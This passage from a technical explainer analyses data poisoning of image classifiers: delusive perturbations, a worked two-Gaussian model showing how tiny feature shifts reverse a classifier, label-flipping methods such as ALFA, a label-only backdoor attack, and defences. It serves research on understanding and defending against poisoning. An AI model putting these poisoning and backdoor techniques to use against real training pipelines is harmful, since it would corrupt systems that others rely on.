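**A change that alters the true label.** In the threshold example, the attacker moves the negatives between −0.1 and 0 to the other side of zero, where the correct label is "positive". These examples make up 5% of the training set, and an expert who checked them would find them mislabelled. The infinite cost only prevents changes to the recorded label, so the label can become wrong when the input moves. Tao and colleagues rule this out by assuming, as adversarial training does, that no change within the budget alters the true class.

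Suppose the attacker had to keep every example on its own side of zero, so that its label stayed correct. A threshold of 0 would then always fit perfectly. The attacker could still open a gap by moving all the positives up by 0.1, and a learner that chose the middle of the gap would set its threshold at 0.05 and have a test error of 2.5%. So at least half of the damage in the original example comes from labels that are no longer correct, unless the learner picks a worse threshold within the gap.

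Pydi and Jog describe the same ambiguity in research on adversarial examples, where some definitions keep the original label throughout the ball and others use the true label at the new point. With the original label, even a perfect classifier makes errors under attack unless the classes lie at least 2ε apart. The two classes in the threshold example touch, but photographs of cats and trucks presumably lie much further apart than 16/255, so it is far safer to assume that the original label still holds for them.

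A perturbation can look slight and still exceed the bound. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it can change colour values along a sharp edge by 100 steps or more. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, the shifted photograph is outside the ball, so the change does not count as a delusive attack. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, by contrast, allows a change of 100 steps to a single colour value.

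The definition allows Δ to be any distance, so it doesn't determine which of these measures to use. Tao and colleagues apply it to MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that joins a handwritten zero to every photograph of a car and a handwritten one to every photograph of a truck. They treat the digits as a delusive perturbation, using a Δ that lets the digits change completely but allows no change to the photographs. A network with standard training scored 99.9% on test images of the same kind, but 49.1%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random. Adding the digits fits the formal definition even though they are clearly perceptible.

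The two-level problem refers to "the" model with the lowest training loss, but many models may tie for the lowest loss. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard ways of breaking such ties. The optimistic rule picks the tied model that best suits the outer player, here the attacker, and the pessimistic rule picks the one that suits the attacker least.

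The 5% limit in the threshold example depends on this choice. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to all negatives, subtracts 0.1 from the positives below 0.2 and adds 0.1 to the remaining positives. Every threshold from −0.1 to 0.3 then has a training error of 10%. A learner that picks 0 has no test error, but one that picks 0.3 has a test error of 15%, three times the 5% limit.

In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) measure attacks cautiously. They consider all models whose training loss is within a small margin of the minimum and judge the attack by the one that does best on clean data. With the simple shift by 0.1 and a margin of one percentage point, the learner could end up at any threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, so the attacker is guaranteed a test error of at least 4%. The paper proves that a best attack exists by this measure if the parameters are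 bounded and the loss functions are continuous.

Ties are normal for deep networks. Vicol and colleagues point out that neither rule describes common algorithms, which start from some initial parameters and follow the gradient to whichever minimum they reach. This matters for the random class patterns, because a network that ignored them and recognised cats in the usual way could also fit the training photographs almost perfectly. The patterns therefore do harm only if training happens to favour them. In one experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues trained two types of network on the same patterned photographs. The ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 11.0% and the DenseNet-121 reached 93.4%, almost the same as after training on clean data, a difference that the definition alone cannot explain.

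A distribution does not record the order of its examples, so an attacker who only rearranges the training set moves it a distance of zero. Rearranging can still harm a learner that uses the order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) tests such attacks, some of which lowered a model's accuracy by about 80 percentage points and others by less than two. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They assume that the learner shuffles the data, and they leave learners that treat the examples as a sequence to future work.

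**A learner that does not simply minimise average loss.** The inner problem describes standard training. For any other learner, the attacker faces a different problem, and the worst training set may be different too. Suppose the learner in the threshold example uses adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 on the data that the attacker shifted by 0.1. Every threshold from 0 to 0.2 then has the same worst-case training error, 10%, so the test error can be anything from zero to 10%, depending on how the learner breaks the tie. (Tao and colleagues prove that the worst-case training error is always an upper limit on the natural risk when the radius is at least the attacker's ε.)

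Liu, Wang and Gao handle this case by putting the adversarial loss into the inner problem, and their existence proof still holds. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) sets the broader goal of harming an arbitrary model, which may also train on additional data. If the additional examples are clean and drawn from $D$, the combined training distribution still lies within the ball, but the attacker controls only part of that distribution.

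## A worked example in many dimensions: how tiny shifts reverse a classifier

In the one-dimensional example, shifting every training example by 0.1 could move the decision boundary by at most 0.1. Tao and colleagues show that the same kind of attack does far more harm in thousands of dimensions, using a classification problem simple enough to solve exactly. They adapted the problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which used it to prove that high accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples can be incompatible.

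### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each example has $d + 1$ features, and each feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The first feature has mean $y$, so it centres on +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The other $d$ features have mean $\eta y$, where η is a small number. In vector form,

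$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$$

Tao and colleagues call the first feature robust and the others non-robust, because a small change can reverse what a weak feature indicates about the label. Their numerical example uses σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A learner that uses only the strong feature classifies $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ of examples correctly, while one that uses a single weak feature classifies $\Phi(0.01) = 50.4\%$ correctly. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so it largely cancels when the learner adds many of them. The sum of 10,000 weak features has a mean of $100y$ and a standard deviation of 100, which makes it exactly as informative as the strong feature. With 90,000 weak features, a learner that uses only their sum would classify more than 99% of examples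 correctly.

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the odds that $x$ is positive equals $2\mu^\top x/\sigma^2$. The best classifier therefore weights each feature by its mean and predicts the sign of $\mu^\top x$. Its prediction is right when $y\mu^\top x$ is above zero. This quantity has mean $1 + d\eta^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

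With 10,000 weak features it comes to 92.1%.

### Reversing or strengthening the weak features

The attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 2η, or 0.02 (an ℓ∞ budget). Tao and colleagues consider two attacks, neither of which changes the strong feature.

To reverse the weak features, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from each one in every positive example and adds 0.02 in every negative example. Their mean changes from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$, so each is now weakly correlated with the wrong class. To strengthen them, the attacker does the opposite, and the mean becomes $0.03y$. Both altered distributions lie within the ∞-Wasserstein ball, since no feature moves by more than 0.02 and every example keeps its label.

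The learner again weights each feature by its mean in the training data. The weights $w$ are now $(1, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$ after reversal and $(1, 3\eta, \dots, 3\eta)$ after strengthening. On clean data, $y w^\top x$ has mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, which gives

$$\text{reversed: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right) \qquad \text{strengthened: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9d\eta^2}}\right)$$

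These formulas agree with the ones that Tao and colleagues derive in their appendix. For σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the accuracies on clean data are:

| Weak features ($d$) | Trained on clean data | Trained on reversed data | Trained on strengthened data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

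The strong feature contributes +1 to the average score. After training on reversed data, 10,000 weak features together contribute 10,000 × 0.01 × (−0.01) = −1, so the average score is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. With 30,000 weak features, their contribution is −3, so the average score is −2 and the classifier is wrong more often than right.

Tao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, for any positive η, reversal does more harm than strengthening, and both do some harm. They also observe that accuracy after strengthening first falls and then recovers as $d$ grows. By the formula, accuracy is lowest, at 82.7%, when $d = 1/(9\eta^2)$, or about 1,111 weak features. The learner gives the weak features three times too much weight, which lowers accuracy when they are few and noisy but matters little when there are very many, because together they nearly always predict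 the right label without the strong feature.

As with the class patterns, testing on held-out training data would not reveal the reversal. The classifier would score 92.1% on that data with 10,000 weak features and 97.7% with 30,000, the same as a classifier trained and tested on clean data.

Reversal and strengthening correspond to the error-maximising and error-minimising perturbations that attackers compute with PGD, except that neither attack moves the strong feature. A classifier trained on clean data gives every feature a positive weight, so the change that most increases its loss on a positive example lowers every feature by ε. The change that most reduces the loss raises every feature by ε, as *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* shows for the logistic loss. Moving the strong feature too would make little difference. With 10,000 weak features, lowering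 its mean from 1 to 0.98 would reduce the accuracy after reversal from 50% to 49.4%.

### How steps of 0.02 add up

The attack moves each feature by a fiftieth of its standard deviation, so a plot of any single weak feature would look almost the same before and after. Yet the attack can lower the classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 15.9%.

Shifts that are tiny in each feature can reverse the classifier because their combined ℓ2 length is large. A shift of 0.02 in each of 10,000 features has length $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$, while the means of the two classes are only $2\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2} = 2.83$ apart. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the shift is a fiftieth of the noise in each feature but twice the noise along the direction of the shift. With 30,000 weak features, the shift has length 3.46 and the means are 4 apart.

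The direction of a shift matters as much as its length. Each of these classifiers has accuracy $\Phi(\|\mu\|_2\cos\theta/\sigma)$, where θ is the angle between its weights and the clean mean μ. Reversal turns the weights by 90° with 10,000 weak features and by 120° with 30,000, and the angle approaches 180° as $d$ grows. Strengthening never turns them by more than 30°. With a budget of 2η, strengthening therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the values of σ, η and $d$.

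Tao and colleagues point out that the analysis extends to any mixture of the two directions. Suppose the attacker does not know which way the weak features point and chooses a random sign for each one, adding the resulting pattern to positive examples and subtracting it from negative ones. About half of the weak features are then reversed and half strengthened, and the accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+5d\eta^2}}\right)$$

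This is 79.3% with 10,000 weak features and 84.1% with 30,000. A random pattern does more harm here than careful strengthening, but far less than reversal.

### Adversarial training on the altered data

Against a linear classifier, the worst change within a radius ε moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers $y w^\top x$, for a total drop of $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training therefore works as if every feature's mean were ε closer to zero. A feature whose mean is within ε of zero gets no weight, because any weight on it would hurt under the worst-case change. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that this rule, called soft thresholding, gives the best linear classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations.

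Suppose the learner uses the attacker's budget of 0.02 as the radius. In the reversed data, the weak features have means of size 0.01, so the classifier gives them no weight and uses only the strong feature. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$ = 84.1% for any $d$. A radius of 0.01 would give the same result.

In the strengthened data, the weak means fall from 0.03 to 0.01 and the strong one from 1 to 0.98. The learner keeps both kinds of feature, with weights $(1 - 2\eta, \eta, \dots, \eta)$, very close to the weights that are best for clean data. If $a = 1 - 2\eta$ is the weight of the strong feature, the accuracy on clean data is

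$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a+d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{a^2+d\eta^2}}\right)$$

| Training data | Standard, $d$ = 10,000 | Adversarial, $d$ = 10,000 | Standard, $d$ = 30,000 | Adversarial, $d$ = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Strengthened | 89.7% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 97.7% |

Theorem 3 of Tao and colleagues states that adversarial training beats standard training on both kinds of altered data whenever η is below 1/3. The limit comes from the strengthened case, where standard training gives the weak features three times their proper weight relative to the strong one, and adversarial training gives them $1/(1 - 2\eta)$ times that weight. The two factors are equal at η = 1/3.

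The first row of the table shows that adversarial training lowers accuracy when nobody has attacked the data. The learner discards useful weak features, so it loses 8 points of accuracy when there are 10,000 of them and nearly 14 when there are 30,000.

Tao and colleagues derive the adversarially trained weights by contradiction, but their proof for strengthened data contains a slip. To show that the weak features keep positive weights, they replace a zero or negative weight with "any positive number" without updating the worst-case change. But the worst-case change for a positive weight points the other way, and too large a weight adds more noise than signal. The step holds for a small enough positive weight, which is all the proof needs, and the theorem of Dobriban and colleagues independently leads to the same weights. Both proofs consider only linear classifiers. This doesn't limit the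 result for standard training, because the best classifier of any kind is linear in this example, but finding the best nonlinear classifier under adversarial training is much harder.

A classifier that is accurate on clean data can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* examines an attacker who strengthens every feature by ε, including the strong one. Adversarial training with radius ε subtracts what the attacker added and produces the ordinary classifier for clean data. With 10,000 weak features, changing each test feature by 0.02 can reduce that classifier's accuracy to 50% or less. Adversarial training drops the weak features only if its radius is at least ε + η, which is 0.03 here. The paper also proves that a radius of 2ε is sufficient for any data distribution.

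### Where the model falls short

The model explains reversal better than strengthening. Tao and colleagues built two attacks on photographs, one resembling each case, and the one resembling reversal did more damage, as predicted. With standard training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 94.62% to 15.70% under that attack and to 61.35% under the one resembling strengthening. But in the model, strengthening can lower accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while the attack resembling it lowered accuracy by 33 points. The error-minimising perturbations of Huang and colleagues lower it even more.

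A larger budget does not remove the discrepancy. If the attacker strengthened the weak features without limit, the strong one would lose all influence and accuracy would approach $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}/\sigma)$, which is 84.1% with 10,000 weak features and 62.4% with 1,000. Accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because every feature the learner relies on still points towards the right class.

The discrepancy seems to depend on the type of learner. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained several types of model on CIFAR-10 photographs with error-minimising perturbations. A linear classifier lost 7 points of accuracy (from 39.13% to 32.09%), a two-layer network lost 24 and a ResNet-18 lost 70 (from 94.45% to 24.17%). Their new attack lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by only 2.5 points but reduced the ResNet-18's to 9.95%. The linear classifier had less accuracy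 to lose, but its loss was much smaller even as a share of its margin over guessing. The small loss of accuracy from strengthening in the two-Gaussian model is thus roughly in line with the results for linear classifiers on photographs, but it is a poor guide to deep networks.

The formulas also assume unlimited data, so the learner's estimate of every mean is exact. Suppose instead that the learner estimates the means by averaging $n$ examples, with σ = 1. The errors in the estimates add about $d/n$ to the squared length of the weight vector. With 10,000 weak features and 1,000 examples, training on clean data gives an accuracy of about 72%, and training on strengthened data gives about 81%. Strengthening helps here because larger means are easier to estimate. By this calculation, it lowers accuracy only with more than about 15,000 examples. Reversal still reduces accuracy to chance level.

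The learner in the model is also ideal in that it weights every feature according to the evidence. Nothing in the model would make it rely almost exclusively on one cue, the way Tao and colleagues think deep networks do with the random class patterns.

As in the threshold example, it is doubtful that the reversed data are still correctly labelled. With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data would assign 84.1% of the reversed training examples to the class opposite their label. Calling this a clean-label attack makes sense only if people judge an example by its strong feature and cannot perceive the weak ones.

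## How delusive attacks differ from label flipping

A delusive attack can resemble label flipping. In the last example, the best classifier for clean data disagrees with most of the labels in the reversed training set, although the attacker changed none of them. Both kinds of attacker want a high error on clean data and have to anticipate how the learner will respond. However, a label-flipping attacker may change labels, while a delusive attacker may only make small changes to the inputs.

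### What each attacker may change

Write the clean training set as $(x_i, y_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$. A label-flipping attacker may change at most a share ρ of the labels but no features, and a delusive attacker may move every input by at most ε. The training sets they can produce are

$$\mathcal{F}_\rho = \Big\{(x_i, y_i') : \textstyle\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i' \ne y_i\} \le \rho n\Big\} \qquad \mathcal{D}_\epsilon = \Big\{(x_i', y_i) : \Delta(x_i, x_i') \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\Big\}$$

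On CIFAR-10, a label-flipping attacker with ρ = 5% can change up to 2,500 of the 50,000 training labels, each to any of the nine wrong classes. A delusive attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can alter all 50,000 images but no labels. The only training set that both attackers can produce is the clean one.

A single flipped label normally puts the data at an infinite distance from the clean distribution, and so outside the ∞-Wasserstein ball. The exception is when a positive and a negative example lie within ε of each other. Exchanging their labels then gives the same two examples as exchanging their features, which keeps the data inside the ball. In the threshold example with a budget of 0.1, a delusive attacker could imitate a label swap between examples at −0.04 and 0.04. Photographs of cats and trucks are presumably never within ε of each other.

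### Choosing which labels to flip

Early research on label flipping attacked support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. An SVM allows training examples on the wrong side of its boundary, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the boundary. The boundary is flat with a linear kernel but can curve around small groups of examples with an RBF kernel.

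In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study of how malicious labels affect support vector machines (SVMs). They proposed a heuristic for choosing which labels to flip and a kernel correction that makes the SVM less sensitive to the flips. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) expressed the choice of labels as a two-level problem, much like the one for delusive attacks but with a yes-or-no decision for each label. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and they gave up an exhaustive search after a month.

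Their algorithm, ALFA, looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier will fit well. It works in four steps:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data and record its loss on every example, with the correct label and with the opposite one.
2. Split each example between its two labels, with weights that add up to one, and train a new SVM on the weighted examples.
3. Shift weight towards the labels on which the new SVM has a low loss and the original SVM a high one, while keeping the total weight on wrong labels within the budget. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.
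4. Flip the labels whose wrong version has the most weight.

Xiao and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. The error of an SVM with an RBF kernel rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

They also measured what share of labels an attacker must flip to raise the error to 50%, the level of guessing, on ten real datasets. These are the medians for 200 training examples, calculated from their results:

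| Labels flipped | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary first | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| At random | 41.1% | 27.5% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 26.5% | 9.7% |

An annotator who mislabels only doubtful cases does little harm, because the SVM already tolerates errors near its boundary, but one who confidently mislabels easy cases does much more. Biggio and colleagues' kernel correction protected the SVM against random flips, but ALFA still did great damage.

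These training sets are tiny, which favours the attacker. With an RBF kernel, ALFA had to flip a larger share of the labels on nine of the ten datasets when the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. On one dataset with 200 examples, flipping only 6.6% of the labels at random was enough, so that classifier was probably not much better than guessing before the attack.

### Wrong labels and deep networks

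Deep networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labelled images to the training data for each correctly labelled one. With α = 100, a convolutional network reached 91% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, even though only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct. Random labelling alone would make 10.1 correct. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 85% with α = 10.

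Networks can also tolerate label errors that are not uniform. In another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made one particular wrong label increasingly common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

This set-up is milder than label flipping, because the added noise removes no correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. They also assume that the errors are random rather than chosen by an adversary. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors but failed on test data. The results are compatible, because completely random labels contain no information about the correct class.

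Simpler models differ in how much label flipping lowers their accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7.05 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any flipping rate tested.

Chosen flips do more harm to networks too. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers distributed training, where many workers compute gradients and a server averages them. A malicious worker knows the current parameters and can flip a limited share of labels in each round. It chooses flips to make the average gradient agree as little as possible with the honest one.

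For softmax regression, a linear classifier that produces class probabilities, they derive the best flips for a single round. Let $g_c$ be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$. Changing the label of $x$ from $y$ to $c$ reduces the agreement in proportion to

$$(g_c - g_y)^\top x$$

The attacker computes this value for every available example and every wrong class, then flips the examples with the largest positive values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that flipping 5% of the labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and that chosen flips clearly outperform random ones. For the same number of flips, access to more of the data can help the attacker more than permission to flip a larger share of the data they can access.

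This attacker chooses new labels in every round, while a delusive attacker perturbs the data once, before training starts. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from a fixed training set with 5% wrong labels.

Flipping a small number of labels works best against a narrow target. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests a vehicle classifier in which trucks make up about 3% of the training data. It reports that changing 48 truck labels to "car", 0.5% of all labels, produced an attack that succeeded on 95.7% of trucks while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by only about 3 points, so the attack is effective as a targeted attack but poor as an availability attack.

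The target can also be a single input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, found a handwritten zero that a linear classifier could classify as a four after two label changes among thousands of training examples. They prove that finding the smallest such set of changes is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They count a set of changes as sufficient if some linear classifier fits the altered labels and misclassifies the zero, even though training might produce a different classifier.

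An attacker can even install a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack called FLIP, which trains models on data with a trigger, then searches for labels on clean images that make a new model follow the same course of training. Of the 1,500 labels flipped in one case, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 were changed to "deer".

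### Flipped labels in the two-Gaussian model

The two-Gaussian model shows why random flips do so little harm to a learner with enough data. Let $p$ be the probability that an example with features $x$ is truly positive, and suppose that every label flips with probability ρ, whatever its features. The recorded label $\tilde y$ is positive if a positive label survived or a negative one flipped:

$$P(\tilde y = +1 \mid x) = (1-\rho)p + \rho(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

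If ρ is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The most likely recorded label is therefore the most likely true label at every point, so the best classifier does not change. The proof does not assume Gaussian data and holds for any problem with two classes.

With 30,000 weak features, and with σ = 1 and η = 0.01 as before, a learner with unlimited data therefore reaches 97.7% accuracy even if 40% of the labels are wrong. The delusive reversal lowers the same learner's accuracy to 15.9% without changing any labels.

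Random flips do more harm when data are limited. Flipping a fraction $\rho$ of the labels multiplies the mean of each feature, as the learner measures it, by $1 - 2\rho$, while the noise stays about the same. A learner that weights features by their estimated means then does about as well with $n$ examples as it would with $n(1-2\rho)^2$ clean ones. At $\rho = 40\%$, 50,000 examples are equivalent to about 2,000 clean ones. Accuracy with 30,000 weak features falls from about 97% to about 82%, and restoring it would take 25 times as much data.

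The same formula roughly predicts what Rolnick and colleagues found. With α random labels for each clean one, $1 - 2\rho$ equals $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the number of clean examples needed grows in proportion to $1 + \alpha$. In their MNIST experiments, 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean examples at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, a ratio of 5, compared with the 4.6 that the formula predicts.

Now let the attacker flip only positive labels, each with probability $r$, so that $\rho = r/2$. A recorded positive is still the more likely label only if $(1-r)p > 1/2$, which means that the odds of a true positive must exceed

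$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{1-2r}$$

The boundary moves into the positive class. This has little effect at first because few examples lie near the boundary, and accuracy is still 96.8% when 20% of all labels are wrong. But at 25%, half of the positives are labelled negative. No example is then more likely to have a positive label than a negative one, so the learner may as well classify everything as negative, and accuracy drops to 50%.

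An attacker who also uses the features to choose which labels to flip can do damage with fewer flips. Suppose the attacker selects the positives closest to the boundary, about 42% of that class, and flips just enough of their labels to give negatives a narrow majority throughout that region. This requires flipping about 10% of all labels. The best classifier for the flipped data then classifies the whole region as negative, and its accuracy on clean data falls from 97.7% to 77.7%.

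No choice of flips can do worse than this against a learner that makes the fewest possible training mistakes. Flipping a share ρ of the labels changes any classifier's training error by at most ρ. The best clean classifier therefore has an error of at most $R^* + \rho$ on the flipped data, where $R^*$ is its error on clean data. The classifier that the learner picks does at least as well there, and its error on clean data can be at most ρ higher still:

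$$R_{\text{learned}} \le R^* + 2\rho$$

To match the 15.9% accuracy of the delusive reversal, the attacker would have to flip at least 41% of the labels.

| Training data, 30,000 weak features | Wrong labels | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Random flips in both classes | 40% | 97.7% | 59.5% |
| Random flips of positives only | 20% | 96.8% | 79.0% |
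| Random flips of positives only | 25% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Flips chosen by features | 10% | 77.7% | 87.7% |
| Delusive reversal | 0% | 15.9% | 97.7% |

The last column assumes that the learner sets aside part of the collected data for testing. On that data, a good classifier scores poorly under random flips, while a bad one scores well under the delusive reversal.

The limit of 2ρ also applies to a delusive attacker who perturbs only a share ρ of the examples. Delusive attacks usually perturb every example, so the limit doesn't constrain them. Real learners can exceed the limit even when few labels are wrong, because they minimise a smooth loss on limited data instead of counting mistakes. A few confident wrong labels can then have a large influence, which ALFA exploits.

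### Finding and repairing the damage

An expert who looks at a truck labelled "deer" sees the error at once. If 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 59 random examples finds at least one error with 95% probability. If 0.5% are wrong, it takes 598 examples. A few errors do not prove an attack, because honest annotators make them too. A delusive perturbation leaves the labels correct, so checking them does not reveal the attack. Like label flipping, the malicious noise in the worm experiments of 2006 depended on wrong labels, while the red herrings did not.

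A learner who has trusted copies of the original images can detect a delusive attack by simply comparing the files. This comparison can't detect label flipping, which, as *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* points out, leaves every image unchanged. Label flipping therefore suits an attacker who works as a paid annotator and never controls the images.

Label flipping changes only the labels, so experts can restore the clean training set by correcting them. Relabelling does not help against a delusive attack, which alters the features and leaves the labels correct.

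Learners can also discard suspicious examples, such as those that a trained model misclassifies. In the two-Gaussian model with 40% random flips, this filter removes about 40% of the data and reduces the share of wrong labels among the rest to 1.5%. After a delusive reversal, the same filter removes 2.3% of the data, and every remaining example is perturbed. As Tao and colleagues note, discarding perturbed examples would waste data even with a perfect detector, and would leave nothing to train on if the attacker had perturbed the whole set.

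Some defences against label flips, called certified defences, come with a guarantee. Gupta and colleagues mention several, including one by Levine and Feizi (2020). It divides the training set into many separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and takes the majority vote. Each flipped label is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. For example, if 180 of 250 models vote "cat" and 60 vote "truck", 59 flips cannot make "truck" win.

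That is 0.12% of the CIFAR-10 labels, so the guarantee is narrow. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) instead obtain guarantees by averaging over random relabellings of the training set. Both methods require the attacker to leave most of the data unchanged. If a delusive attacker perturbs every photograph, all 250 models train on perturbed data and the voting guarantee no longer holds.

### Perturbed photographs with the surrogate's labels

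An experiment by Fowl and colleagues makes the boundary between the two attacks less clear. They used PGD on a surrogate trained on clean photographs to make error-maximising perturbations for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed photographs with their true labels classified only 6.25% of the clean test photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing. They then replaced each label with the class the surrogate predicted for the perturbed photograph, so a dog that the surrogate classified as a cat was now labelled "cat".

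| Training data | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs, true labels | 94.56% | 92.24% | 94.90% |
| Perturbed photographs, true labels | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.16% |
| Perturbed photographs, surrogate's predicted class | 78.98% | 74.95% | 78.55% |
| Perturbed photographs, surrogate's probabilities | 75.69% | 75.88% | 70.26% |
| House numbers, surrogate's predicted class | 30.19% | 31.13% | 40.31% |

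A classifier trained on the correctly labelled photographs in the second row is useless, while one trained on the data in the third and fourth rows is fairly good, even though most of those labels look wrong to a person.

Fowl and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain useful features of the wrong class. A network trained on dog images with added cat features learns to associate those features with the label "dog", so it later classifies clean cat images as dogs. To test this, they perturbed each class towards a specific other class. The trained networks confused clean images of the target class with the class that had been perturbed towards it.

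In a further test, they perturbed photographs of each class towards another class and relabelled them to match, so cats were labelled as frogs and frogs as trucks. They then removed all the photographs of cats. The network still recognised clean cats, which it must have learned to do from photographs of other things. The removed photographs had been its examples of frog features, so it failed on clean frogs and tended to call them trucks.

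Another possible explanation for the success of relabelling is that the new network copies the surrogate's boundaries between classes. The surrogate learned these from clean data, and its predictions reveal them. Copying them would be enough in the two-Gaussian model. If the learner labels the reversed examples by the clean classifier's rule, the best classifier for them is the clean classifier, which has 97.7% accuracy. Pure noise labelled by that rule would give the same result.

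The last row of the table shows a test of this explanation. Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate label photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, which contain no animals or vehicles. Networks trained on these reached 30% to 41% accuracy, so copying accounts for some of the gain but apparently not most of it. The control is imperfect, since house numbers may reveal less about the surrogate's boundaries than photographs of animals would.

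The relabelling method comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each photograph towards a target class and labelled it as that class. In one version they chose the target at random, so the photograph's visible content did not help predict its label. Networks trained on these data still did far better than guessing on ordinary test photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations exploit non-robust features.

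Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some adversarial perturbations exploit a peculiarity of one trained model and do not contain features of another class. He constructed perturbations that fool one particular model but do not transfer to others. Networks trained on these examples with the target labels learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Delusive attacks rely on transfer, so the successful ones presumably use mostly perturbations that do contain features of another class.

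For error-maximising perturbations, then, it is reasonable to describe a delusive attack as a form of label flipping, because the labels are wrong for the features that the network uses, even though they match the content that people see. The description also fits the reversal in the two-Gaussian model, where the strong feature agrees with the label but the weak ones indicate the opposite class.

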